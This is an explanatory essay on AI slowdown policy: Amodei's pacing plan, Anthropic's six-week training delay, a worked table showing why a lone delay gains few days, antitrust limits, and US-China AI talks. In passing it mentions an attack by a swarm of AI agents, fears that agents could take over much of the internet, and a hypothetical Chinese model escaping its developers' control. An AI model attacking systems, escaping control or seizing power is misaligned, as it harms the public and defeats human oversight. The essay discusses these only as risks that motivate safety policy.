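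OpenAI bore the burden of both pauses, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. But it also had the most to gain from controlling its own agents, since its customers and regulators would hold it responsible for the next attack. A pause like this may be worthwhile even for a company that cares only about itself, just as a warship may be worthwhile for a small ally that also uses it to patrol its own fishing grounds.

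### Amodei's three steps

Amodei argued in his September essay that AI companies should slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

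His plan had three steps, each requiring the cooperation of more people than the last.

| Step | Who has to act |
| --- | --- |
| Give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have | Each company, by itself |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with help from their governments |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments and verify compliance | Governments |

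Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do in the banks they oversee. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic would have to expose its work to outsiders, while a rival could benefit from the resulting reassurance without admitting evaluators of its own. Amodei therefore asked governments to make other frontier companies do the same. Having evaluators in place would make a later promise to slow down easier to check, though it does not itself slow development.

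On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. By signing, xAI accepted outside checks in principle, but it did not agree to slow down.

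The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown by then. Amodei described the accord as "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's stock market listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The companies adopted the least demanding part of Amodei's plan within weeks, but the harder part, a limit on the rate of progress, required more than signing an agreement.

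### What a six-week delay gained

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and did not follow any particular incident. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It could extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress.

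Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a company produced a new model every 90 days and couldn't start work on the next until the new one was available, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

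Anthropic lost time to the delay and reassigned some of its best staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only eleven days, and its shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. The rise suggests that shareholders were not very worried about the delay, but it doesn't show that they approved of it, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating that weekend.

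The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. To see how a 42-day delay can gain so little time, suppose company A would reach a dangerous capability in 300 days, company B in 310 and company C in 330.

| Who delays by 42 days | First company to get there | When | Days gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
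| Nobody | A | Day 300 | 0 |
| A | B | Day 310 | 10 |
| A and B | C | Day 330 | 30 |
| A, B and C | A | Day 342 | 42 |

If A delays alone, the world gains only the 10 days by which A leads B, and A drops from first place to last. A delay by B alone would gain nothing. If C is the only one to refuse, it moves from last place to first. The first company to finish sets the date, so extra time is close to a weakest-link good. The example leaves out any benefit from A's safety work, which could make A's model less dangerous when it arrives.

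One year of extra time, the low end of what Amodei hoped for in September, is more than a hundred times the AI Futures Project's estimate. A company acting alone could not gain nearly that much time, even if it was willing to accept the losses.

OpenAI replied within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI also proposed shared safety standards but considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Neither Landymore's account of the reply nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions a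 matching delay by OpenAI.

### Why a handful of companies cannot simply agree

In the example, all three companies might prefer a shared delay of 42 days to none, but each would still want to be the one that broke it, as firms in a cartel do. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Their leaders also had to worry about companies that had signed the White House accord but promised nothing about pace.

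AI companies could try to agree by contract to hold back better models, but competition law is an obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and such a contract looks much the same to a court. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court said such arguments were a matter for Congress. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

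Companies have two legal options. A company can decide alone to delay its own model, as Anthropic did, or companies can lobby together for a law that binds all of them. Amodei chose the second option in November, when he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and measures to pace the frontier. The pacing measures would block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A law would address both companies that hold out and the fear of prosecution, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

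A short delay may not require the participation of Chinese developers. If they are six to nine months behind, as Freedom Frequency estimates, all the leading American companies could delay by six weeks and still be ahead. A delay of one or two years could give Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

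### Whether a slowdown serves the leader

Some critics think Amodei wants a slowdown because his company is ahead. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes his fears as a convenient way to crush his competition. These critics find some support in Amodei's own writing. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that is behind could reasonably object to a rule that keeps it behind.

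Safety rules can also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose hosting evaluators and carrying out the required tests costs every company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. A leading company could therefore support expensive rules for everyone and extend its lead.

Other critics complain that Anthropic is moving too fast. On the day of its stock market listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to stay at the frontier and adopt practices that other companies then copy. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's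 safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example makes its rivals race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

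In Anthropic's defence, a speed limit would bind the leader first, because a rule about waiting before using a much more powerful model doesn't affect a company that doesn't have one. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, but he supports several of Amodei's proposals, including leaving AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

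Even if Anthropic's motive were selfish, the slowdown would be just as useful to everyone else. Olson's privileged group depends on a member that gains enough to provide the collective good alone, and DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. But others would have reason to refuse to join if they believed that a slowdown mainly protected Anthropic's position. The Soviet Union had the same reason to end a test moratorium that preserved an American lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is more persuasive on this point than its essays, because it gives rivals time to gain on the company.

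### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The third step in Amodei's plan, coordination between governments, began sooner than the second. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, both governments said in statements that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

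Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

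The leaders also seem to have agreed that AI needed some guardrails, but it is unclear what they had in mind. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) calls the guardrails "minimum", while columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "joint" and notes that he gave no details. According to the Chinese account it cites, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

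| Date | What the two sides agreed or discussed | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments |
| September | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Statements by both governments |
| November | Guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |
| November | AI always under human control | China's account |

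Neither government gave up much. A dialogue takes some officials' time, and an incident channel requires a government to admit that something has gone wrong. A government could free-ride on the channel by receiving the other's warnings without reporting its own accidents. Nothing in the table limits the size of a training run or the number of chips either country may use.

Even so, the channel could be useful. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and Beijing told Washington, American officials would learn about the danger and see that Chinese officials were worried about it. Governments in an assurance game need this kind of evidence about each other. The scientists' talks in Geneva also restrained nobody by themselves, but the nuclear test moratorium followed within months.

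Unlike Eisenhower, Trump has not offered to stop. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. In November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but he also has less to lose, since the country that is ahead would give up more if both slowed down.

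BigGo Finance reports that the United States also tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new restrictions among the threats to the improvement in relations. The restrictions may give American companies more room to slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the United States wants restraint mainly from its rival. With only two governments involved, the leaders could meet three times in a year, but they still had not agreed on who should slow down.
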